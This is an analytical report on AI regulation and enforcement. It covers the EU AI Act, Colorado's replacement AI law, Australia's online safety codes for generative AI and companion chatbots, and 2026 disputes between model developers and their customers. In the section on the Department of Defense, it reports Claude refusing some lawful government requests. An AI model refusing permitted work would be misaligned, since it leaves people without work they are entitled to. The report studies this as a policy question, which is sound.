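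Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). But nobody has to meet the high-risk duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Until the duties apply, a survey can measure companies' preparations or intentions but not their compliance.

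### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it before any company had to obey it. The original act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' effects every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed that law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), they failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the law's start from February to June 2026. A working group that included lawmakers and staff from the governor's and attorney general's offices then tried to reach an agreement.

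Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes it as the result of several years of negotiations between people who wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers, and people worried about the cost to business. Many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid Colorado because of the original act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad support from both parties.

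This is closer to joint negotiation than New York's rule-making was, although companies had no formal veto. The deadlock gave each side some power to block the other, but the delays helped opponents of the original act more than its supporters, because companies did not have to comply with it in the meantime.

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments for deployers but still requires them to inform consumers and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a person. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

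The law also changes who pays for harm. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that under the old act, a developer and a deployer could each have been liable for all of the harm. Under the new one, each is liable for its share of the fault, and a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. A developer whose terms forbid a use will find it easier to leave liability for that use with the deployer.

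The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027. But xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged Colorado's legislation in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. LawFuel reports that a court order suspending enforcement of the old act also covers the new one. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, and xAI will file that request only after the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The law could therefore take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it.

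Colorado offers evidence about how bargaining changes a law, but none yet about compliance. More companies may well obey the new law, because it is easier to obey. Whether consumers gain depends on how much the yearly assessments would have protected them, and no company ever had to carry one out.

### Regulating deployers directly or through developers

New York put its duties on the companies that use hiring tools and told vendors they weren't responsible for the audits. Williams and colleagues weigh that choice against two alternatives, regulating model developers and relying on liability or guidance.

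Laws that bind deployers place duties directly on the company that creates the risk. If the homework company weakens a model's safeguards while retraining it, a regulator can require the company to test the retrained model and report any incidents. The regulator can also act against the company without relying on the developer, which may be abroad or may not know what its customer has done.

Downstream firms are hard to regulate because they are numerous and varied, small ones bear a disproportionate share of the cost of regulation, and many don't know enough about the underlying model to find its faults. Bias auditors in New York also lacked this knowledge, since neither they nor the employers who hired them usually had access to the vendor's training data. Because of these difficulties, Williams and colleagues would limit direct duties to firms that could raise risks to an unacceptable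 level. Such a limit helps only if outsiders can tell which firms it covers. New York's definition also excluded many employers, but it depended on facts that only the employers knew.

A regulator could instead require developers to build in safeguards and restrict how customers modify their models. One improvement to a model can protect the users of thousands of products. This is consistent with the finding that most content violations in the GPT Store also appeared in the plain model. But developers may restrict harmless uses too, and if their safeguards fail, a regulator with no power over deployers can't step in directly. Developers also can't make sure that a manager reads an application before rejecting it.

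Relying on liability and guidance keeps regulation narrow. Courts can deal with harms that no rule-maker anticipated, and a government can publish guidance quickly and correct it as it learns. Williams and colleagues warn that liability and guidance may not be enough. A victim can sue only if she knows what happened, and a job applicant may never learn that a tool rejected her. A small deployer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

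New York's experience also suggests that liability can discourage the disclosure that other rules depend on. If an honest audit can be used as evidence against the employer that publishes it, some employers will hide it. Wright and colleagues discuss a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use an audit against the company that published it. This would probably produce more audits, and less flattering ones. But it would also deprive people harmed by the tool of evidence, so a legislature might reasonably offer it only to employers that fix the problems an audit reveals.

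Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance to both model developers and downstream firms now, include downstream risks in any rules for model developers, and prepare targeted duties for downstream firms in case those measures fail. This seems sensible for dangerous modifications of powerful models, where a few developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. It works less well for hiring, where much of the risk comes from how an employer uses a score. A law that regulated only vendors could require an accurate tool and good instructions, but someone would still have to visit the employer to check whether it followed the instructions.

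## Safety codes drafted with industry

In Australia, industry associations write the first draft of online safety rules, unlike in New York, where the city wrote the hiring rules and employers could comment on them. If a regulator called the eSafety Commissioner finds the Australian draft good enough, she registers it as a code that binds the whole sector. Otherwise, she can write a binding standard herself. Both codes and standards apply to AI products, so Australia is a rare case of industry-drafted and regulator-written rules operating under one regulator. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also came out of long talks with industry, but it covers only the model developers that sign it.

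### Who can refuse what in Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner has to ask industry for a code before she can make a standard. Her office, eSafety, says she can make a standard only if she isn't satisfied that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards". Parliament can disallow a standard but doesn't review codes in this way.

This is close to joint negotiation, because neither side can produce a code without the other. But industry cannot block regulation by refusing to agree, because the Commissioner can then impose a standard. Inman Grant (2023), the Commissioner, told the industry associations in a letter about the draft code for messaging services that she intended to impose a standard for any sector whose code she rejected.

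Most companies bound by a code don't take part in the talks. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), the Commissioner sent her 2024 requests to five associations, which represent companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Roblox. The associations invited more than 250 other parties to comment. Unless the homework company belonged to one of the associations, it could only have submitted comments.

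### The drafts the Commissioner refused

The first round of codes dealt with the worst material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In April 2022, the Commissioner asked six associations to draft codes for eight sections of the online industry. In February 2023, she told them that their drafts probably fell short, and they submitted new versions in March. She registered five, postponed her decision on the search engine code, and refused two, one for websites, apps and file storage and the other for messaging, email, online games and dating services.

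The main dispute over the first of these was about file storage. The draft required high-risk websites, but not storage services such as iCloud or Google Drive, to look for known images of child abuse. The associations said they couldn't agree to extend the duty "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) answers that widely used tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, often without examining the content itself, and that some large storage companies already used such tools.

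The Commissioner also objected to an exemption for storage companies that considered themselves unable to review material users reported. These companies needed a policy but didn't have to enforce it. She worried that companies would judge their ability by their existing systems and never improve them.

The messaging code failed for a related reason. It did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to detect known illegal material. eSafety quoted the Commissioner as calling these basic requirements "non-negotiable", so industry had little room to bargain on the most contested points.

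The search engine code was delayed because search companies had begun adding generative AI tools to their products, and the draft did not deal with the risk that these could produce abuse images or terrorist propaganda. The Commissioner asked for a new version within four weeks. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, the associations submitted one after about ten weeks, and she approved it in September 2023. Industry changed the draft to deal with AI, but it knew that refusing would probably lead to a standard.

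### What the imposed standard requires of AI services

After refusing the two codes, the Commissioner drafted two standards to replace them, consulted the public for 31 days, and registered the standards in June 2024. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which covers websites and apps, includes specific duties for generative AI.

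The standard applies its main AI duties to services that people could use to generate pornography or material too extreme for Australia's classification scheme. A service falls outside this category if its controls make the risk "immaterial". The remaining services must try to prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation and terrorist material. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) adds that they must regularly test their models and fix any problems they find, look for child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and warn people who search for it.

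Platforms where users upload models for others to use, such as Hugging Face, have different duties. Their terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to keep each model from producing child sexual exploitation or terrorist material. If the platform learns that an uploader has broken this term, it must enforce the contract. In court, the platform must produce evidence showing what it did and that its actions were appropriate.

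This legally requires platforms to enforce a condition they might otherwise ignore. When a platform closes someone's account for breaking the terms on this material, the standard also requires it to keep that person from opening another, which may be hard in practice.

The standard has much lighter requirements for companies that supply trained models for businesses to build into their own products. It puts these services in the lowest of three risk tiers. They have to answer requests about risk assessments, tell the Commissioner about changes that increase certain risks, and keep records. Anthropic would therefore have few duties as the homework company's supplier, while the homework company would be responsible for what its app produced.

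### The industry-drafted rules for companion chatbots

The second round of codes is meant to keep children away from pornography, serious violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Commissioner asked for drafts in July 2024. In April 2025 she told the associations that none was good enough yet. In June she complained that the rules on AI companion chatbots didn't cover chatbots inside messaging and social media services. The associations revised the drafts, and she registered three codes in June and the other six in September.

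A company that adds a companion chatbot to an app, a messaging service or a social network now generally has to assess whether children could use it to produce restricted material. Under eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the code for websites and apps, the company rates the risk separately for pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm, serious violence and instructions for violence. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of these types of material automatically falls into the highest risk tier for that type.

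Services in the highest tier have to check users' ages. Those in a lower tier can instead use technology that stops the chatbot from producing the material. The acceptable ways to check age include facial age estimation, photo ID matching, credit card checks and a parent's confirmation. Asking users to type in their birth year isn't on the codes' list, and eSafety says self-declaration doesn't work. A homework app with a chatbot tutor could probably avoid age checks under this code if the tutor reliably refused to discuss sex or self-harm in detail.

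As in New York, the company initially decides which rules apply to it. It can call its chatbot's risk immaterial and do less. But here the regulator can check that claim from outside by talking to the chatbot.

The website code and the standard now cover many of the same companies, though for different material.

| | Imposed standard | Industry-drafted code |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Child sexual exploitation, terrorism, serious crime and drugs | Pornography, self-harm, serious violence |
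| High-risk AI services | Prevent the worst material, test models and fix faults | Assess risks to children, check ages in the highest tier |
| Platforms for uploaded models | Make uploaders reduce the risk of misuse, enforce this | Tell customers to obey Australian content law, enforce this |
| Suppliers of models to businesses | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |

The code's duties for model platforms look weaker than those in the imposed standard. The code requires a platform to have terms that tell customers to obey Australian law on this material, and under its guidance, existing terms may already be enough. The standard requires uploaders to reduce the risk before anyone misuses the model. Industry may have bargained for the lighter duty, but it could also be lighter because adults can legally make much of what the code covers, while child abuse material is illegal for everyone.

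The code and the Commissioner's standard agree on how to treat suppliers of models to businesses. The industry associations proposed a light duty for these suppliers in the code, but the Commissioner had already chosen the same approach in her own standard, so industry influence during drafting can't fully explain why the duty is light.

### Time and penalties

The standards took about a year longer than most of the codes, based on the dates in eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* and *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

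| Rules | Request to industry | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-round codes | April 2022 | December 2023 | 20 months |
| First-round search code | April 2022 | March 2024 | 23 months |
| Two imposed standards | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| Three second-round codes | July 2024 | December 2025 | 18 months |
| Six second-round codes | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 months |

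Imposing a rule isn't necessarily slower than negotiating one. The standards took 32 months, but nearly 14 of those were spent on failed negotiations that the Commissioner could not legally skip. The standards took effect almost 19 months after her refusal, which is roughly as long as a complete round of codes took. Negotiators also asked for more time in both rounds. In the second, the Commissioner moved the deadline from December 2024 to the end of February 2025, partly so that the associations could take account of a new law on children's use of social media.

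The penalties for breaching codes and standards are similar. In 2023, a company that kept breaking either one risked nearly A$700,000 a day. By September 2025, the maximum was A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. However, under the Online Safety Act, a company that breaches a standard can face a penalty straight away, while one that breaches a code can face a penalty only if it then disobeys the Commissioner's direction to comply. This second chance resembles the first step of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

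### Early enforcement in Australia

The standard for websites and apps has had some effects. In late 2025, the Commissioner announced that, after her office raised concerns, Hugging Face had changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. After a formal warning, a British company also withdrew its "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, from Australia.

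The withdrawal changed one company's behaviour in one country. Hugging Face has changed its terms, but someone still needs to check whether uploaders follow them. 10a Labs found models without safety training on Hugging Face, and a useful follow-up would count how many of them remain available and can still produce illegal images.

Figures for companion chatbots will take longer. The code for websites and apps took effect on 9 March 2026, and companies don't have to submit their first compliance reports until at least 12 months later. The Commissioner can ask each company for only one report a year. These reports will describe what the company has done and why it thinks this is appropriate, so someone will still have to test the chatbots.

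The Commissioner can question companies before then. After registering the codes, she used a separate power to make several providers of AI companions explain how they protect children. eSafety warned that ignoring such a notice could cost up to A$825,000 a day. It said one popular service, Character.ai, had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia. The answers may at least show which safeguards the companies claim to have.

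### How the EU's code of practice came about

The European Union's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, firms that build on their models, academics and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

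Companies were consulted on the code but could not block its text. Each developer could still decline to sign it. The drafters therefore had a reason to make the code acceptable to the largest developers, since it would have been of little use without their signatures.

The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

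Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can take the developer's commitments into account when setting a fine. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and they may get more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, so it can't use the code to show compliance but must still follow the Act. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

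### What the EU code passes on to deployers

The code binds model developers, and little of it affects the companies that build on their models. Developers must give those companies documentation that covers matters such as the model's intended uses, how to integrate it, and any usage policy. They must also answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. The homework company could use this information to find out what Claude was designed for before selling it to children. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

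The copyright chapter requires developers to forbid customers from using the model to infringe copyright or, for open-source models, to warn users against this in the documentation. The safety chapter mentions giving access only to vetted users as one measure a developer might choose for a dangerous model.

The code does not require developers to make their customers use age checks or human review. A developer that met its duties for the model itself could supply the model for the FoloToy bear and still comply with the whole code. Age checks and human review depend on the developer's own terms or on other laws, including Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act.

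### Whether industry weakened the EU drafts

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large developers had used privileged access to the drafters, including workshops held specially for them, to weaken the text. In the second draft, developers of the most powerful models had to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that they might consider, and this is the change that best supports the groups' complaint.

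The drafters described the third version as more streamlined and refined in response to feedback. There is a reasonable case for taking discrimination off the compulsory list, since it often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, which the developer may not know. But the same is partly true of manipulation, which stayed on the list. The final text partly reversed the change by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify their models' risks.

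The text changed between drafts while developers had access to the drafters, but this doesn't prove that the access caused the changes. Other participants were commenting at the same time, and the drafters may have reconsidered on their own. Meta's refusal to sign is also hard to explain if developers got most of what they wanted.

The Australian drafts, by contrast, became stricter on AI companions after the Commissioner complained. She could refuse a code and impose a standard, which gave the associations a reason to compromise. The European Commission could also have set common rules itself if the EU code had failed, but the code's drafters needed companies to sign it as well as stay in the talks.

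### Signatures, registrations and behaviour

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines up to the same maximum that large deployers face. By early October it had held these powers for only two months, which is too short a period to compare how signatories and non-signatories behave. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

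Comparing signatories with non-signatories would be difficult even with several years of data, because careful developers may be the most likely to sign, just as careful firms may be the most likely to seek verification. A better study would compare each developer's practices before and after it signed, and check whether non-signatories changed theirs over the same period.

Neither regime has yet produced figures on how often companies keep the required safeguards working. Registration shows only that a code legally binds a sector, and a signature shows only what a developer has promised. The Commissioner called the second round of Australian codes proof that cooperation with industry can work, but she said this on the day she registered the last of them, six months before they took effect.

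When the Australian figures arrive, they will not show by themselves whether drafting with industry improves compliance. The Commissioner imposed standards only where talks had failed, so the standards cover the duties companies resisted most. Compliance with them could be lower because scanning private files is expensive and unpopular, whoever writes the rule. It could be higher because the standards took effect earlier or because the regulator pays more attention to child abuse material.

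The timing makes the contents even harder to compare. The associations submitted the website code that was later refused in March 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commissioner finished her standard more than a year later. Her standard covers generative AI in more detail partly because people knew more about it by then. The associations' later code also includes detailed AI duties.

The fairest comparison between the website standard and the website code would use companion chatbots that fall under both. Each company answers to the same regulator for both, so differences in size, staff and attitude matter less. Testers could measure how often each chatbot produces material that the standard prohibits and how often its age check lets a child through. They would still need to account for lost customers, because a filter against child abuse material drives away almost no legitimate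 customers, while an age check may drive away many.

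## Disputes between model developers and business customers

Developers seldom name the business customers they penalise, so outsiders usually learn of a dispute only when one side publicises it or goes to court. Three disputes became public in 2026. The customers were a start-up that depended on its developer, a large software company with several suppliers, and a government department that could retaliate against its developer.

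### Anthropic's suspension of Belo

Belo is an Argentine company whose app lets people in Latin America send money abroad, exchange currencies and use prepaid cards. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 of Belo's Claude accounts at once. Belo's staff lost their saved conversations and the links they had set up between Claude and other software. The disruption Mint describes affected the company's internal work and not its app, so Belo was a business customer rather than a deployer. A deployer that lost access might have had to take its product offline.

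Anthropic told Belo in a notice that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of usage policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. The notice did not name the rule that Belo had supposedly broken. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, wrote on X that he had no idea which one it was and complained that the only way to appeal was to fill in a Google form.

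Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's post, which had spread widely among developers and founders. Molina said the suspension was apparently a false positive. He posted an email in which Anthropic said it had investigated his appeal and apologised for the inconvenience. Molina credited the publicity, but the appeal form may have been enough by itself.

According to Anthropic, its staff checked the automated findings before the suspension, but the decision was still wrong. A human reviewer adds little if she sees only the signals that led the software to the wrong result, or has only a minute for each case.

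Even fairly accurate monitoring can produce many wrongful suspensions, because most customers follow the rules. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers and 1,000 of them seriously violate its policy. If it suspends 900 of the violators and wrongly suspends one in 200 of the other customers, 495 of the 1,395 suspended companies will be innocent, which is more than a third.

Wrongful suspensions also give companies less reason to comply. In the earlier invented example, the homework company pays $40,000 a year for a safeguard because dropping it would create a 15% chance of losing $300,000, an expected loss of $45,000. If companies that obey every rule also have a 5% chance of being wrongly and permanently suspended, keeping the safeguard lowers the company's risk by only ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $30,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company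 would save money by dropping it.

A quick and accurate appeal would restore the incentive to comply. If the developer reinstated innocent companies within a day, and the interruption cost each of them $2,000, the 5% risk would cost a compliant company $100 a year on average. Complying would cost $40,100 in total, and violating would again cost $45,000. This works only if the developer can tell innocent companies from guilty ones on appeal, which probably requires someone to talk to the customer.

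Molina concluded that a software company should never rely on one AI supplier for critical work. He said Belo, which already had access to Google's Gemini, would move its software development to OpenAI's Codex if Anthropic did not fix the problem soon. He acknowledged that using several suppliers has drawbacks, including higher training costs and conversation histories scattered across systems. Many companies therefore end up "marrying" a provider with a good record.

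A second supplier limits the harm a company suffers when a developer suspends it, whether the company was careless or the developer made a mistake. Developers that suspend customers by mistake therefore encourage them to find a second supplier, which also weakens the threat of suspension when it is justified.

### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February.

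Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would get no new ones. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies run by Musk had not. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule.

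OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had waited to see how Cursor behaved under SpaceX, it might have lost this right. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a more capable model, and said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used the model.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off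 AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026).

The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. It gave almost no detail about the protections, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

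Competition could also explain the original decision. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted Cursor so it could compete with other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the cutoff made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex.

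The evidence doesn't fully support either explanation. OpenAI was already selling Codex while it supplied Cursor, so competition between the two products can't by itself explain why it acted in August. But SpaceX's purchase had also made Cursor part of a rival model developer. The cutoff would have done limited damage to Cursor, both because of the 5% figure and because programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool through their own OpenAI accounts. That exception is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated worry, since the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned, though OpenAI could at least have closed those accounts one by one.

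The December agreement gave a competitor Astra, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI mainly wanted to keep its models from that competitor. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI's real reason was concern about trust. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion.

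OpenAI may also have used the notice as leverage. It had to cancel within the contractual window or lose the option, and cancelling gave it 76 days to bargain for better terms. This would explain both the notice and the reversal, though neither company has described it that way. Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate here because a ban on using a model's output to train rival models serves both.

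Withholding new models was a milder penalty than suspension. Cursor could keep serving its existing users, but its product would have become less attractive as competitors added Astra. OpenAI accepted some risk, since it kept supplying its older models for three months to a company whose owner it said it did not trust. A developer could use the same penalty against a deployer that was slow to add a safeguard, if the deployer wanted the latest model. The homework company might not, because an older model can explain fractions well enough.

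### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more power over its supplier, Anthropic, than Belo or Cursor had over theirs. It began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This history comes from Anthropic's own court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

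Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Department officials worried that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept the two restrictions.

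Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors in general to accept "all lawful uses". If the department had made an exception for Anthropic, other developers would probably have asked for one too, so it had a reason to refuse even limits it did not expect to matter in practice.

The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March the department sent notices designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. They could still use it in other work, and the designation upheld in September does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

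Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk largely as the risk of sabotage or other malicious conduct by an adversary.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law, covering "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on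 what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers. The disagreement matters to any developer that sells to the department, because usage policies are meant to restrict customers.

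Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's argument that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. According to the petition, the majority called the procedural failings harmless because a proper process would not have changed his decision. The majority may be right about Hegseth, but a right to be heard does little for a company if denying it has no consequences.

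On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny a rehearing, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remained in force in late November while the court's decision was pending.

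The talks before the designation show how a powerful customer can get a developer to loosen its rules. Anthropic says it gave up all but two restrictions before the department took any formal action against it. Some of the dropped restrictions may have made little sense for a military customer, so the concessions don't necessarily mean that safety suffered. But a small deployer that asked Anthropic to drop the same rules would almost certainly have been refused, whatever its reasons.

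Anthropic's method of enforcement also became a problem for it when the majority cited the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", which prevent the model from performing certain tasks. Limits built into a model apply even when nobody is checking, so they secure compliance more reliably than limits that exist only in a contract, which the customer must choose to obey. That reliability also worries a customer that wants to decide for itself how to use the model.

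Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses that the company considered dangerous, but it couldn't prevent the department from pursuing them with another model. How much the refusal protected people depends on the terms of the department's contracts with other developers. Those developers also know what refusing cost Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company puts its lost business at billions of dollars. That estimate comes from a company suing over the loss, but even a much smaller loss would make most suppliers hesitate to insist on similar limits.

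### Bargaining power, notice and the ability to switch

| | Belo | Cursor | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the penalty | Anthropic | OpenAI | The department, on Anthropic |
| Stronger side | Anthropic | Neither clearly | The department |
| Notice | None | 76 days | Months of talks, but no formal notice beforehand, Anthropic says |
| Way to contest it | Online form, public post | Direct talks | Lawsuits in two courts |
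| Customer's alternatives | Gemini or Codex, without its saved work | Models that already served about 95% of traffic | Other developers' models |
| Result | Access restored after 15 hours | New contract after 96 days | Undecided in late November |

Cursor depended on OpenAI much less than Belo depended on Anthropic, and it got far better treatment. Its contract guaranteed notice and its executives could speak directly to OpenAI, while Belo could only submit a form. The homework company would be in Belo's position, or a worse one if its chief technology officer had few followers on X.

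Bargaining power may explain only part of the difference in notice. OpenAI feared what SpaceX might do later, so it could wait. Anthropic's software had flagged what looked like violations in progress, and a real fraudster given 76 days' notice would have continued the fraud during that time. Immediate suspension can be justified in such cases, but it makes a fast appeal more important, because the developer acts before hearing from the customer.

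Developers also have a reason to keep their notices vague. If a developer told a fraudster exactly which signals had exposed him, he could avoid them next time. But Anthropic could have told Belo which rule it had supposedly broken without revealing how it detected the violation. It could also have let Belo's staff read their old conversations during the appeal, perhaps with an exception for dangerous material. Both changes would have reduced the harm to Belo without requiring Anthropic to negotiate its safety rules with customers.

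Lawsuits gave Anthropic the most formal protection of the three, but they took the longest. More than eight months after the designation, the company had won in one court and lost in another, and defence contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic could survive the wait because it has many other customers, but a start-up that relies on one supplier for its only product would need an answer in days.

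### Why reported disputes are unrepresentative

Companies that developers suspend by mistake usually have more reason to complain publicly than companies that broke the rules. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 companies, 50 of them by mistake. If 40% of the wrongly suspended companies complain in public, and 2% of the others do, the press will hear 20 justified complaints and 19 unjustified ones. A reader might conclude that about half of the suspensions were mistakes, when only 5% were.

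Most of the mistakes can also go unreported. In this example, 30 wrongly suspended companies say nothing, perhaps because they have no audience or fear annoying a supplier they need. One person who replied to Molina claimed the same thing had happened twice to their companies, without warning or explanation. Nobody appears to have checked the claim, and the developer may have had good grounds for those suspensions.

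News coverage also misses disputes that are settled privately. If a developer discovers that a large customer has skipped a required human review, the two can agree on a deadline for fixing the problem and tell nobody, which both would prefer to a public argument. Such cases might be the best evidence that negotiation produces compliance, or they might mostly involve developers overlooking violations by customers who pay well. Breaches that developers never detect don't reach the news either, unless an outsider finds them.

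The reports that do appear vary in reliability. The account of Belo's suspension, including the emails from Anthropic, comes almost entirely from Molina. OpenAI had an interest in making SpaceX look untrustworthy, but part of its case rests on Musk's sworn testimony. Judges examined arguments from Anthropic and the government, although the most detailed account of the two sides' negotiations comes from Anthropic's petition.

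These disputes also have little to do with the everyday requirements that developers want deployers to meet. Belo apparently broke no rule, OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any, and Anthropic and the department disagreed about which rules should exist. None of the three customers was accused of leaving out an age check or a human reviewer. FoloToy's suspension was closer to that kind of problem, but it became public because a consumer group had bought and tested the bear.

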